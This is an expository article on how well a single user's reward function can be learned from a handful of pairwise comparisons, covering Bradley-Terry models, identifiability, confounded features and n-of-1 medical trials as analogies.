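# Statistical limits on learning an individual user's reward function from a few examples

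## What a personal reward model estimates, and from what data

A reward model is a statistical model that predicts how much people will like a response from an AI system. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and then trains the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. A personal reward model is the same kind of model, but it predicts the preferences of one user, usually from the few choices that user has made. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) write in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* that there are usually 5 to 15 pairs of responses per user. They add that a choice comes without a reason, so an observer cannot tell whether the user liked the content of an answer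 or only its presentation.

Whether so few choices are enough to determine one person's taste depends on the number of choices, how much users differ from one another, and how consistently each user chooses.

### Why a shared model loses opposite tastes

Standard practice is to pool many people's choices and fit a single reward model to all of them. Suppose one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another user prefers the reverse. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that the opposing preferences cancel, so the shared model gives both answers nearly the same reward and satisfies neither user. The pooled data would look the same if both users were indifferent. A single fit therefore treats real disagreement as random noise around one agreed ranking,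 as Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a simple game to measure the loss from ignoring differences between users. A player picks one of two responses, and a user drawn at random judges the pick. Suppose users prefer the first response 51% of the time. A player who doesn't know who the user is does best by always picking that response, which displeases the user 49% of the time. If each user has a firm preference, a player who knows who the user is can please everybody. If instead every user wavers, choosing the first response 51% of the time, knowing the user's identity doesn't help. The benefit of a personal model therefore comes only from differences between users, and the pooled 51% doesn't show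 how large those differences are. Barreto and colleagues also show that when users all agree, a model that distinguishes between them may need more training examples to reach the same accuracy as one that doesn't.

Medicine has long distinguished between similar quantities. A trial of a painkiller estimates an average effect, the mean difference the drug makes across all the patients in the trial. A doctor may want an estimate more specific to one patient, and can look at the mean effect among people of the same age, sex and medical history, which statisticians call a conditional average effect. This is still an average, and a patient may get no relief from a drug that helps most people like her. She wants to know the individual treatment effect, the difference the drug makes to her. One way to estimate it is an n-of-1 trial, in which one patient takes each treatment several times in random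 order. A shared reward model corresponds to the average effect, and a model that adjusts its predictions for a user's age or country corresponds to the conditional average effect. A personal reward model is meant to describe the individual user, whose repeated choices are like the repeated treatments in an n-of-1 trial.

### Rewards, choices and weights

A reward function gives each response a number, higher for responses the user likes more. Nobody observes these numbers directly, so researchers usually estimate them from pairwise comparisons, each of which records a user's choice between two responses to the same prompt.

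Researchers could ask for grades instead, but people grade by different standards, and those standards change. LM Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that its founders chose this format because they saw no easy way to hold so many people to one grading scale. Later votes support this choice. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tracked votes on pairs of models that never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share slipped in the first months, when votes were few, but showed no trend in 2024.

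To get from choices back to rewards, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a user chooses response A over response B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. An equivalent statement is that the log-odds of choosing A, the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, equal the difference in reward. With equal rewards the user picks either response half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The formula thus has inconsistency built in: a user who likes A more by one unit still picks B in 27% of comparisons.

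This assumption can fail. LM Arena ranks language models with the same formula, giving each model one score for all voters, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the votes violate this assumption. This may be because voters differ in how much they care about attributes that related models share, but the Arena data cannot separate this explanation from effects of similarity within a single vote.

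A reward function over all possible text has far too many unknowns for a dozen choices to settle. Researchers cut the number down by describing each response through a short list of features, such as its length or formality, and writing the user's reward as a weighted sum:

r(A) = w₁f₁(A) + w₂f₂(A) + … + w_K f_K(A)

Here f₁(A) to f_K(A) are the values of the K features for response A, and the features are the same for every user. The weights w₁ to w_K measure how much one particular user values each feature. In the method of Barreto and colleagues, a neural network learns the features from the pooled choices of many raters. The features then stay fixed, and the system estimates only a few weights for each new user.

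The weights a method permits affect whether it can represent users who disagree. Some methods, including that of Lee and colleagues, require weights of zero or more that add up to one. With a single feature, this rule forces all users to agree on which response is better. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on artificial users built to hold opposite preferences on 37% of response pairs. With one feature, LoRe, an earlier method with the same restriction, correctly predicted 51% of new choices, which is close to chance. A version that allowed weights of either sign predicted 89%. LoRe did as well once it had two features, because one could then reward what the other penalised. The paper also splits each user's weights into a part common to the population and a personal deviation from it, which is a convenient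 way to think about a single user.

### A running example: detailed or concise answers

One numerical example will serve throughout. It has a single feature, which measures how detailed an answer is, and each user has a single weight w on that feature. Every comparison sets a detailed answer against a concise one, and the two differ by exactly one unit of the feature. The difference in reward is then w itself, and the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks to

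P(detailed over concise) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

Across users, w follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.75. A user at the mean chooses the detailed answer 62% of the time. About 25% of users have a negative w and prefer concise answers.

| User's weight w | Share of users with a lower weight | Chance of choosing the detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 2% | 27% |
| −0.25 | 16% | 44% |
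| 0.00 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 1.25 | 84% | 78% |
| 2.00 | 98% | 88% |

Economists have long used models in which weights vary across people according to a specified distribution, which they call mixed logit. *MixDPO* (2026) applies these models to language models and traces their use in research on transport, marketing and health. The example here uses a normal distribution for convenience, but its centre is realistic. Averaged over all users in the example, the detailed answer wins 61% of comparisons, or odds of 1.56 to 1. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people choose among first responses from four models and found that each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. One unit of detail in the example therefore corresponds to about 100 characters of text. Kirk and colleagues did not assign lengths at random, so some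 of the longer answers may have won for other reasons. Their pooled figure also doesn't measure the spread between users, and the example's standard deviation of 0.75 is an illustrative value.

In this example, a system that plays the game described earlier without knowing anything about individual users should always bet on the detailed answer, and it will be right 61% of the time. A system that knew every user's weight exactly would bet on the concise answer for the quarter of users with negative weights, and it would be right 66% of the time overall. The gap is small because most users in the example have weak preferences and often contradict themselves. For a user with a weight of −1, however, betting on the concise answer instead of the detailed one raises accuracy from 27% to 73%.

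### How many choices real users supply

Most large preference datasets have many users but few votes from each. The January 2024 edition of the LM Arena data contains 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. The average was still low in the larger log that Chen and colleagues studied, which runs to August 2024 and contains 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, or 3.7 per identifier. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports more than 3 million votes and millions of participants by April 2025.

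Even these averages overstate how much usable data a typical user provides. About 19% of the votes in the later log are ties and another 17% reject both answers, which leaves about 2.3 decisive choices per identifier. The identifiers come from network addresses, so a family sharing one connection may count as a single voter and a commuter as several. On the unchanging pairs of models, the most active 1% of identifiers account for 22% of the votes, so the typical visitor casts fewer votes than the mean.

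Studies of individual users have to discard almost everyone in their datasets. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) started with an Arena dataset of 13,383 users and kept the 115 with at least 25 votes, under 1% of the total. *PerSPL* (2026) dropped ties and required 25 comparisons per user for training, plus more for testing, and only 38 users qualified. Ryan and colleagues required just five pairs per user but kept only conversations on which tastes could plausibly differ, which left 131 Arena users with a median of seven pairs each.

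In the running example, a user at the population mean prefers detail. If that user makes three choices, as in a typical Arena visit, there is a 32% chance that they will pick the concise answer at least twice and so appear to prefer brevity.

PRISM was designed with individuals in mind and has more data on each person. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and paid them to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated up to four responses in the first turn of a conversation and two in each later turn, using a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Researchers convert these ratings into pairwise comparisons, and the number of comparisons depends on their method. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report a median of 19 per person, while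 Ryan and colleagues, who formed every possible pair within a turn and then filtered the result, report 22. Forming every pair inflates the count somewhat, because four rated responses yield six pairs from only four ratings, and one careless rating affects three of those pairs.

Researchers must also hold out some of the pairs from fitting and use them only to test predictions. Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 held-out pairs per user across 1,029 PRISM users, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 32. For a user with 15, one more or one fewer correct prediction changes the measured accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

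Getting more data from each person takes money and patience. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected from paid annotators in five countries, has a median of 67 comparisons per person. A chatbot company cannot ask its customers to spend an hour rating responses, so the Arena figures are probably the better guide to how much data ordinary users will volunteer.

More comparisons help only if the responses differ in the feature of interest. PRISM instructed its models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings. That was sensible for the study's purposes, but it leaves little data for learning whether a given participant prefers long or short answers.

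## Deciding what to estimate and what comparisons can reveal

Whether PRISM's lack of long answers matters depends on what a developer wants to know about a user. A researcher who studies what people value needs the user's weights. A team that forecasts behaviour needs the probability that the user will pick one response over another. A service that lists several answers needs a ranking of them. A chatbot normally shows one answer, so its developer needs to identify only the best response among a few candidates.

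For a given set of responses, the weights determine the choice probabilities, the probabilities determine the ranking, and the ranking determines the best response, but the later targets don't determine the earlier ones. In the running example, users with weights of 0.5 and 2 both prefer the detailed answer, so a chatbot should give it to both, even though the first user chooses it 62% of the time and the second 88%. Data that determine the weights therefore determine the other targets too, while identifying the best response takes the least data. With ten candidates, a full ranking involves 45 pairwise orders, and the best response involves only the nine that include the winner.

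*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) generalises this reasoning. It groups together the reward functions that no amount of a given type of data can tell apart. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if all the reward functions in a group lead to the same result. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) applies a similar idea to choosing responses. The reward model only has to put them in the right order, so its probabilities can be wrong.

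Knowing how a user ranks outcomes is not enough to choose between actions when their outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a risky action that usually turns out well and a safe one that is always mediocre. Choosing between them requires knowing how much better the good outcome is than the mediocre one. A single choice shows only which option the user prefers. Over many choices, how often the user picks each option can show how strong the preference is, but only because users are inconsistent. A perfectly consistent user would pick the detailed answer every time, whether their weight on detail was 0.1 or 5.

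The target also affects which questions are worth asking. Methods that select questions often try to learn as much as possible about the weights. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that this wastes questions on weights that hardly affect the decision. In one test they simulated users with different views on good writing, asked them about comments from a veterinary forum, and checked the learned rewards on a philosophy forum. Questions selected for the intended use gave better results than questions selected to learn the weights. The simulated users were unusually reliable, however. About 95% of their answers matched their true rewards, compared with 62% for the average user in the running example.

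### What cancels out of a comparison

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Some quantities are not identifiable from comparisons, however many questions the user answers.

Comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of a user's rewards. Choice probabilities depend only on r(A) − r(B), so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether a user loves both answers or hates both. If every response has its own unrelated score, they also cannot show whether the best answer to one prompt pleases the user more than the best answer to another. A model with shared features can do better, because what it learns from one prompt about the user's preference for detail also applies to the next. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) confirms that comparisons can identify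 such a model's weights even when none of them links one group of responses to another.

The scale of the rewards is also unidentifiable, because it is mixed up with the noise in the choices. Suppose a consistency factor a multiplies the reward difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(r(A) − r(B))))

A user with a weight of 1 on detail and a consistency of 1 chooses the detailed answer 73% of the time. So does a user with a weight of 2 and a consistency of 0.5, who cares twice as much about detail but chooses less carefully. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which studies raters of unequal reliability, proves that choices reveal only the product of a rater's reliability and the reward difference.

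The Bradley-Terry model sets a to 1, so the estimated weight also reflects the user's consistency. A larger weight may then mean a stronger taste or more consistent choices. The standard deviation of 0.75 in the running example combines differences in taste and in consistency. Setting a to 1 does not affect the ratio of two weights for the same user, because a cancels. It also does not affect the ranking or the best response. The prediction of the next choice is unaffected too, provided the user stays equally consistent.

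More flexible models make the ambiguity worse. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that if a model gives each response its own average reward and its own amount of noise, pairwise choices cannot identify the two together. It proposes asking two more questions about each response on its own, each testing whether the response meets a fixed standard.

### Features that always vary together

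Shifts and changes of scale do not change the ranking, but confounded features can reverse it. Suppose the running example has a second feature, length, and every detailed answer the user sees is also one unit longer. Over an unlimited number of comparisons, the user picks the longer, more detailed answer 62% of the time. The difference in reward is the sum of the two weights, so the choices determine only that sum, which is 0.5. All four rows below fit the data perfectly.

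| Weight on detail | Weight on length | Pairs already seen: more detail, longer | New pair: more detail, same length | New pair: more detail, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| 1.5 | −1 | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 62% | 38% | 18% |

*Each percentage is the chance that the user chooses the more detailed answer; differences are one unit.*

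Comparisons between long, detailed answers and short, plain ones are enough for a developer who will only ever offer those two kinds, but they don't show whether this user would like dense, compact answers. Fitting software will still return an estimate. A common technique that penalises large weights would assign 0.25 to each feature here, but the even split comes from the penalty, not from the user's choices.

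Comparisons also can't reveal the weight of a feature that never varies within a pair, for the same reason. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* gives a general condition that rules out both problems, which is that no weighted combination of features stays constant within every group of responses linked by comparisons. In the table, detail minus length is a combination that does stay constant. Showing the user some pairs of equal length but different detail would make it possible to separate the effects of the two features.

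When features are closely but not perfectly correlated, as they often are in practice, their weights are identifiable but take much more data to learn. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how well a set of comparisons covers the differences that matter, and call this its connectivity. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary least. Suppose the differences in detail and in length each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The eigenvalues are then 1.9 and 0.1. If the user's preferences are weak, learning the difference between the two weights takes about 19 times as many comparisons as learning their sum to the same precision.

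Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity for real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP, a dataset built from Reddit, had over four times the connectivity of the one trained on HH-RLHF, and its accuracy was 78%, compared with 74%. But connectivity didn't fully explain accuracy. Training on UltraFeedback's own data gave 82% despite lower connectivity than SHP, probably because the learned rewards were further apart. Four datasets that differ in many other ways are also weak evidence for a general rule.

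### Why a single weight in a low-rank model has no meaning

A model can also learn features from data, as in the method of Barreto and colleagues. These features don't come with names, as length and detail do, and the weights on them raise another identification problem. In a low-rank reward model, such as *LoRe* (2025), each user's reward is a personal mixture of a few reward functions that all users share.

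If the columns of a matrix V represent the shared functions and a vector w holds the user's weights, then a response with numerical representation e has the reward e·Vw. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and each user's w with R⁻¹w leaves every prediction unchanged, because e·(VR)(R⁻¹w) = e·Vw.

For example, suppose one shared function rewards detail, another rewards formality, and a user's weights on them are 0.5 and 1. An equally good model keeps the detail function but replaces the formality function with one that rewards detail and formality equally, which changes the user's weights to −0.5 and 1. The total reward for detail is still −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the total for formality is still 1. But the weight on the detail function alone would suggest that the user likes detail in the first model and dislikes it in the second.

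The product Vw, the user's overall direction, doesn't depend on this arbitrary choice. It is the combination of response properties that raises this user's reward. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the overall directions of users and of the population. They warn that a change of basis can make a single column of V look arbitrarily similar to a named concept, such as confidence, without changing any prediction. The angle between two users' weight vectors is also an unreliable measure of how alike they are, because it changes with R. Requiring weights to be positive and sum to one, as *LoRe* does, rules out many of these changes of basis but has the drawback already described for users with opposite tastes.

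Confounded features limit what the data can reveal about even the overall direction. If detail and length always varied together in the data, no choice of V could separate them.

### People like the user, and the user

A new user has made no choices yet, so developers often use a persona instead, a short description such as "a 34-year-old nurse who speaks Spanish". A model that receives only this description can at best learn the average taste of people who fit it, like a conditional average effect in medicine. Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* that even their "individualized" effects describe groups rather than single patients.

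*On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) shows how far such an average can lie from the effect on one person. In its example, a person's treatment effect is 1 + x + z, where the researcher records x but not z. Both have a mean of zero, with standard deviations of 1 for x and 3 for z. Their correlation is −1/3, so people with a high x tend to have a z low enough to cancel it, and the average effect is exactly 1 at every value of x. A perfect study would find that the treatment helps every recorded group equally. Yet individual effects have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the treatment harms roughly 36% of people, whom a larger study of the same kind could not identify.

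In a second example from Vegetabile, the average effect rises with the square of one characteristic and falls with the square of another, so the same person can belong to one group that benefits on average and another that is harmed. Predictions based on personas have the same problem. Nurses might like detail on average while Spanish speakers do not, and the prediction for a Spanish-speaking nurse would then depend on which facts the persona includes.

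Suppose that, in the running example, recorded characteristics explain a quarter of the variance in users' weights, which would make a persona fairly informative. Weights within a group would then have a standard deviation of 0.65, so in a group with a mean weight of 0.8, about 11% of members would still prefer concise answers. A user's weight is the group mean plus a personal deviation, and data on other members of the group can improve only the estimate of the mean. Evidence about the deviation has to come from the user. Some systems write personas from users' own earlier choices, and these personas can contain that evidence.

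Individual preferences are easier to measure than individual treatment effects in one respect, because someone comparing two AI responses sees both at once and can judge another pair a minute later. A patient either takes the drug or goes without, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2025) concludes that the individual effect is impossible to estimate from one outcome per patient. An n-of-1 trial gets around this by repeating the treatments on the same patient, but the condition must recur and each treatment must wear off. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a trial of sleep deprivation in which each of eight periods took three days, because the participant needed two nights to recover from a short one. Repeating a preference question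 is faster, although a user who recognises a pair may just repeat the earlier answer.

Repeating a comparison estimates a user's average preference across occasions, but that preference may change from one occasion to the next. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, observe that a treatment effect can change over time even for one subject, and find that reasonable definitions of the effect can give it opposite signs. A user who generally likes detail may want brevity when in a hurry, so a developer has to decide whether to estimate the user's usual preference or their current one.

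### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

The analysis so far assumes that the user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Without that assumption, unlimited comparisons still reveal how often the user would choose each response in every pair shown, but there may be no set of rewards that reproduces those frequencies. Under the formula, the log-odds of choosing A over B plus the log-odds of choosing B over C must equal the log-odds of choosing A over C, and a real user's choices may not satisfy this condition.

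Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model then recovers the closest approximation it can express. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. The fitted rewards therefore depend on which pairs the user compares, so two developers who showed the same user different pairs could end up with different weights even after collecting unlimited answers.

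In their simulation, more data improved the learned rewards but left much of the error in the predicted choice probabilities. They altered a set of choice probabilities so that no rewards could reproduce them, while keeping the closest approximation the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned rewards, measured against that approximation, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas with the unaltered probabilities it fell to 2.8 points. This kind of error may not matter to a developer who wants only the best response, because the approximation can still rank that response first.

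### When users overlook part of a response

It can also put the wrong answer first. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies users who miss things. A user may split their choices evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious mistake that is hard to spot. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing's model separates them:

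log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward the user would assign after careful thought. The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format, and attention measures how strongly the difference in reward affects the choice. If there is no default and attention is the same for every pair, attention acts like the consistency factor a and leaves the ranking intact. If attention varies from pair to pair, it can distort the ranking.

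Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A. The user picks the better response more often than not in every pair, choosing A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison still ranks B above A because B beats C so often, and collecting more of the same comparisons only makes this wrong ranking more certain.

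Xing proves that for any set of rewards, some combination of attention and defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, so a more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem. Even when the level of attention is known, the information an answer carries about a reward difference scales with the square of attention, so halving attention roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

The best response can mean the one a user would pick at a glance or the one they would pick after reading carefully. Ordinary choices are reasonable evidence about the first, but poor evidence about the second when the important differences are hard to see, as with a subtle error in medical advice.

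Some of the expected symptoms appear in real data, but the data don't identify their cause. In 15,001 Arena votes on 32 language models, Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, so no single score per model could represent it, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically clear but small. Because the votes come from many people and many prompts, disagreement between voters could produce it even if no voter overlooked anything.

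A developer needs evidence beyond the choices to tell indifference from oversight, and response time is one candidate. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but the time taken carried some. People averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. Kaufmann and colleagues built a training method that ranks choices by speed, for instance within each annotator, and treats faster choices as stronger preferences. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a Bradley-Terry model. However, the simulated response times were generated to depend on preference strength, and judging angles is much simpler than judging text. A user who chooses quickly between two long answers may have a strong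 preference or may not have read to the end.

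## Checking that users differ in stable ways

The running example assumes that users' weights on detail have a standard deviation of 0.75. A developer with real data has to find out whether users differ at all. If every user had a weight of 0.5, their choices would still vary, because each would pick the concise answer 38% of the time. Personal models fitted to a dozen choices per user would assign these identical users different weights by chance alone. Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients seem to respond differently to a drug, and they have a standard study design for checking it.

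### Repeating a treatment in the same patient

Roughly 40% of patients with major depression improve clearly during a course of treatment. *Response heterogeneity* (Norbury and Seymour, 2018) explains why improvement alone doesn't show that a patient responded to the treatment. Symptoms rise and fall by themselves, and questionnaires measure them imprecisely, so some of these patients would have improved anyway. Patients who enter a trial when they feel worst are especially likely to improve, an effect called regression to the mean. A placebo group shows how many patients improve without the drug, but not which of the treated patients improved because of it.

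An n-of-1 trial gets closer to an answer by repeating treatments on the same patient. Researchers at McMaster University in Canada proposed the name in the 1980s, but the idea is older. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) traces it to Cushny and Peebles, who gave patients at an asylum in Kalamazoo each of three sleeping drugs on several nights, with untreated nights in between.

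Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, describes a common modern version. Each cycle of the trial has two periods, and the patient takes treatment A in one and treatment B in the other, in random order. Researchers measure the outcome near the end of each period, when the previous treatment should have worn off, then subtract the result under A from the result under B to get one difference per cycle. The average of these differences estimates the effect in this patient, and their variation from cycle to cycle shows how much of that estimate could be chance.

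When several patients follow the same protocol, researchers can also check for a patient-by-treatment interaction, which means that the effect of the treatment truly differs from patient to patient. Araujo and colleagues distinguish this from differences in the patients' general health. A man may have higher blood pressure than his neighbour on every drug and still gain exactly as much from each one. With k cycles per patient, the variance that researchers observe has two parts:

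variance of patients' average differences = variance of true effects + (variance between cycles) / k

Separating the variance of the true effects from the variance between cycles requires at least two cycles per patient, because a single cycle supplies only one number for each patient. The differences within each patient give the variance between cycles, and subtracting its contribution from the observed variance across patients gives the variance of the true effects.

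Senn works through a simulated asthma trial of 12 patients, most of whom completed three cycles. On average, patients could blow out 195 mL more air in one second on treatment B than on treatment A. The averages for individual patients ranged from 50 to 348 mL, but chance alone could explain this spread. Within a patient, the difference between B and A varied from cycle to cycle with a standard deviation of 158 mL. That variation alone would give the 12 averages a standard deviation of about 100 mL, and their actual standard deviation was 99 mL. The sevenfold range is therefore no evidence that B works better in some patients than in others.

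### A feared side effect that mostly disappeared

Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, but many patients stop taking them because of muscle pain. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports the StatinWISE trial, which recruited 200 people who had stopped a statin for this reason or were considering it. Each person took a statin for three two-month periods and an identical-looking placebo for three others, in random order. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew which was which. In the last week of each period, the patients rated their muscle symptoms daily from 0 to 10.

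Among the 151 people with ratings from both treatments, muscle symptoms were no worse on the statin, averaging 1.68 compared with 1.85 on the placebo. The estimated effect of the statin was −0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.14. Eighty people withdrew, but withdrawals because of intolerable muscle symptoms were only slightly more common during statin periods (18) than during placebo periods (13).

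These patients had drawn the opposite conclusion from their own experience. Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) explain how in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*. People tend to stop a statin when their symptoms are at their worst and restart it once the symptoms have gone, so their symptoms tend to improve after stopping and return after restarting, whatever the drug does. A chatbot that shortens its answers after each complaint about length and lengthens them when the complaints stop would collect equally misleading evidence about its user.

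Howard and colleagues also describe SAMSON, a similar trial with 60 patients that added months without any tablets. It too found no significant difference between statin and placebo. Some patients felt reliably worse in the months when they took tablets, but about equally so on statin and placebo. Their stable personal response was to taking a tablet rather than to the statin, probably because they expected harm. Repetition can show that a response is stable, but identifying its cause also requires a suitable comparison.

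The individual results of StatinWISE are harder to interpret than its average. Of the 113 people who completed the trial and discussed their results, 17 scored at least one point worse on the statin. Ordinary fluctuation over three periods of each treatment would produce some differences of that size in both directions, so the statin may not have harmed all 17. But an average effect near zero doesn't rule out that statins cause pain in a small group of people.

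### Real differences in response to blood-pressure drugs

The four main types of blood-pressure drug work about equally well on average. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, Sundström, Lind and colleagues (2018) planned to test whether the choice between them matters for individual patients. Each patient would take four drugs, two of them twice, over six treatment periods in random order, separated by a week of placebo. The repeats help show whether a patient responds better to one drug or just took it at a better time of year.

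*Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023) reports a trial that randomised 280 people in Sweden with mildly raised blood pressure. Of these, 270 completed 1,468 treatment periods with a median length of 56 days. Responses to the drugs varied between patients by more than chance could explain. AkdÄ, the drug commission of the German medical profession, adds that the repeat periods confirmed the first results in the same patients.

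Four of the six possible pairs of drugs showed clear variation between patients. The trial ruled out large variation for the other two pairs: lisinopril and candesartan, which act in similar ways, and hydrochlorothiazide and amlodipine, which act differently. User preferences could follow the same pattern, for instance with stable disagreement about detail but only random disagreement about formality, so a developer should check each feature separately.

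The researchers estimated that personalised treatment could lower systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, by an extra 4.4 mm Hg on average. DAIC (2023), a cardiology magazine, notes that this is twice the effect of doubling the dose of a drug chosen without regard to the patient. The size of the gain depends on which fixed choice of drug is used for comparison. PACE-CME's *Substantial variation in SBP response to common antihypertensive drugs* (2023) reports a gain of 3.1 mm Hg over lisinopril, the best single drug. This is the fairer measure of what personalisation adds, just as a personal reward model should have to beat the policy of always offering the detailed answer. Both figures come from a fitted model, and a doctor would still have to find out which drug suits which patient. I.M. Matters (2023) adds that some patients did not take their drugs as instructed,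 and that the trial tested only one drug at a time, whereas many patients take combinations.

### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose a developer shows many users the same two answers, each user chooses once, and half pick each answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) points out that at least three very different populations would produce this result. The users may all be alike and choose inconsistently, they may belong to two camps with firm, opposite tastes, or they may have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer.

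| Population | Single answers | Same user contradicts own first answer | Users who would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, inconsistent users | 50/50 | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps | 50/50 | 0% | 0% |
| Indifferent users forced to choose | 50/50 | 50% | 100% |

A personal model would benefit users in opposed camps, but not users who are indifferent between the answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no analysis of single, anonymous choices can tell a population of opposed camps from a population of indifferent users, however many choices the developer collects.

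Asking the same users again separates the opposed camps from the other two populations, as repeated cycles do in medicine. Let p be the chance that a particular user picks the detailed answer, and let p̄ be the average of p over all users. Two different users, drawn at random, disagree with probability

2p̄(1 − p̄) = 2p̄ − 2p̄²

One user who answers twice gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over users, this is

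2p̄ − 2 × (average of p²)

Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves 2 × (average of p² − p̄²), which is twice the variance of p across users. Saravanan and colleagues score a choice as +1 or −1, so a user's average answer is 2p − 1. They define persistent disagreement, written τ, as the variance of that average answer across users. It equals four times the variance of p, which gives the identity

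disagreement between users − disagreement of users with themselves = τ / 2

If two different users disagree 40% of the time and a user asked twice gives different answers 32% of the time, the gap is 8 percentage points and τ is 0.16. The variance of p is then 0.04, so users' chances of picking the detailed answer have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The share of all variation in choices that comes from stable differences is the gap divided by the disagreement between users, which is 8/40, or 20%. The other 80% is inconsistency within users.

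In the running example, the share is even smaller. Two different users disagree in 47.6% of cases, and a single user asked the same question twice gives different answers in 42.5%, so τ is about 0.10 and stable differences account for 11% of the variation.

The identity assumes that a user's taste stays the same between the two answers and that the second answer does not depend on the first. A user who remembers the first choice and repeats it will look more consistent than they are, which inflates τ. If a user's taste changes between sessions, the calculation counts that change as chance, which lowers τ. The order of the two responses on the screen should also vary, because otherwise users who habitually click the left-hand response would appear to have firm preferences about content.

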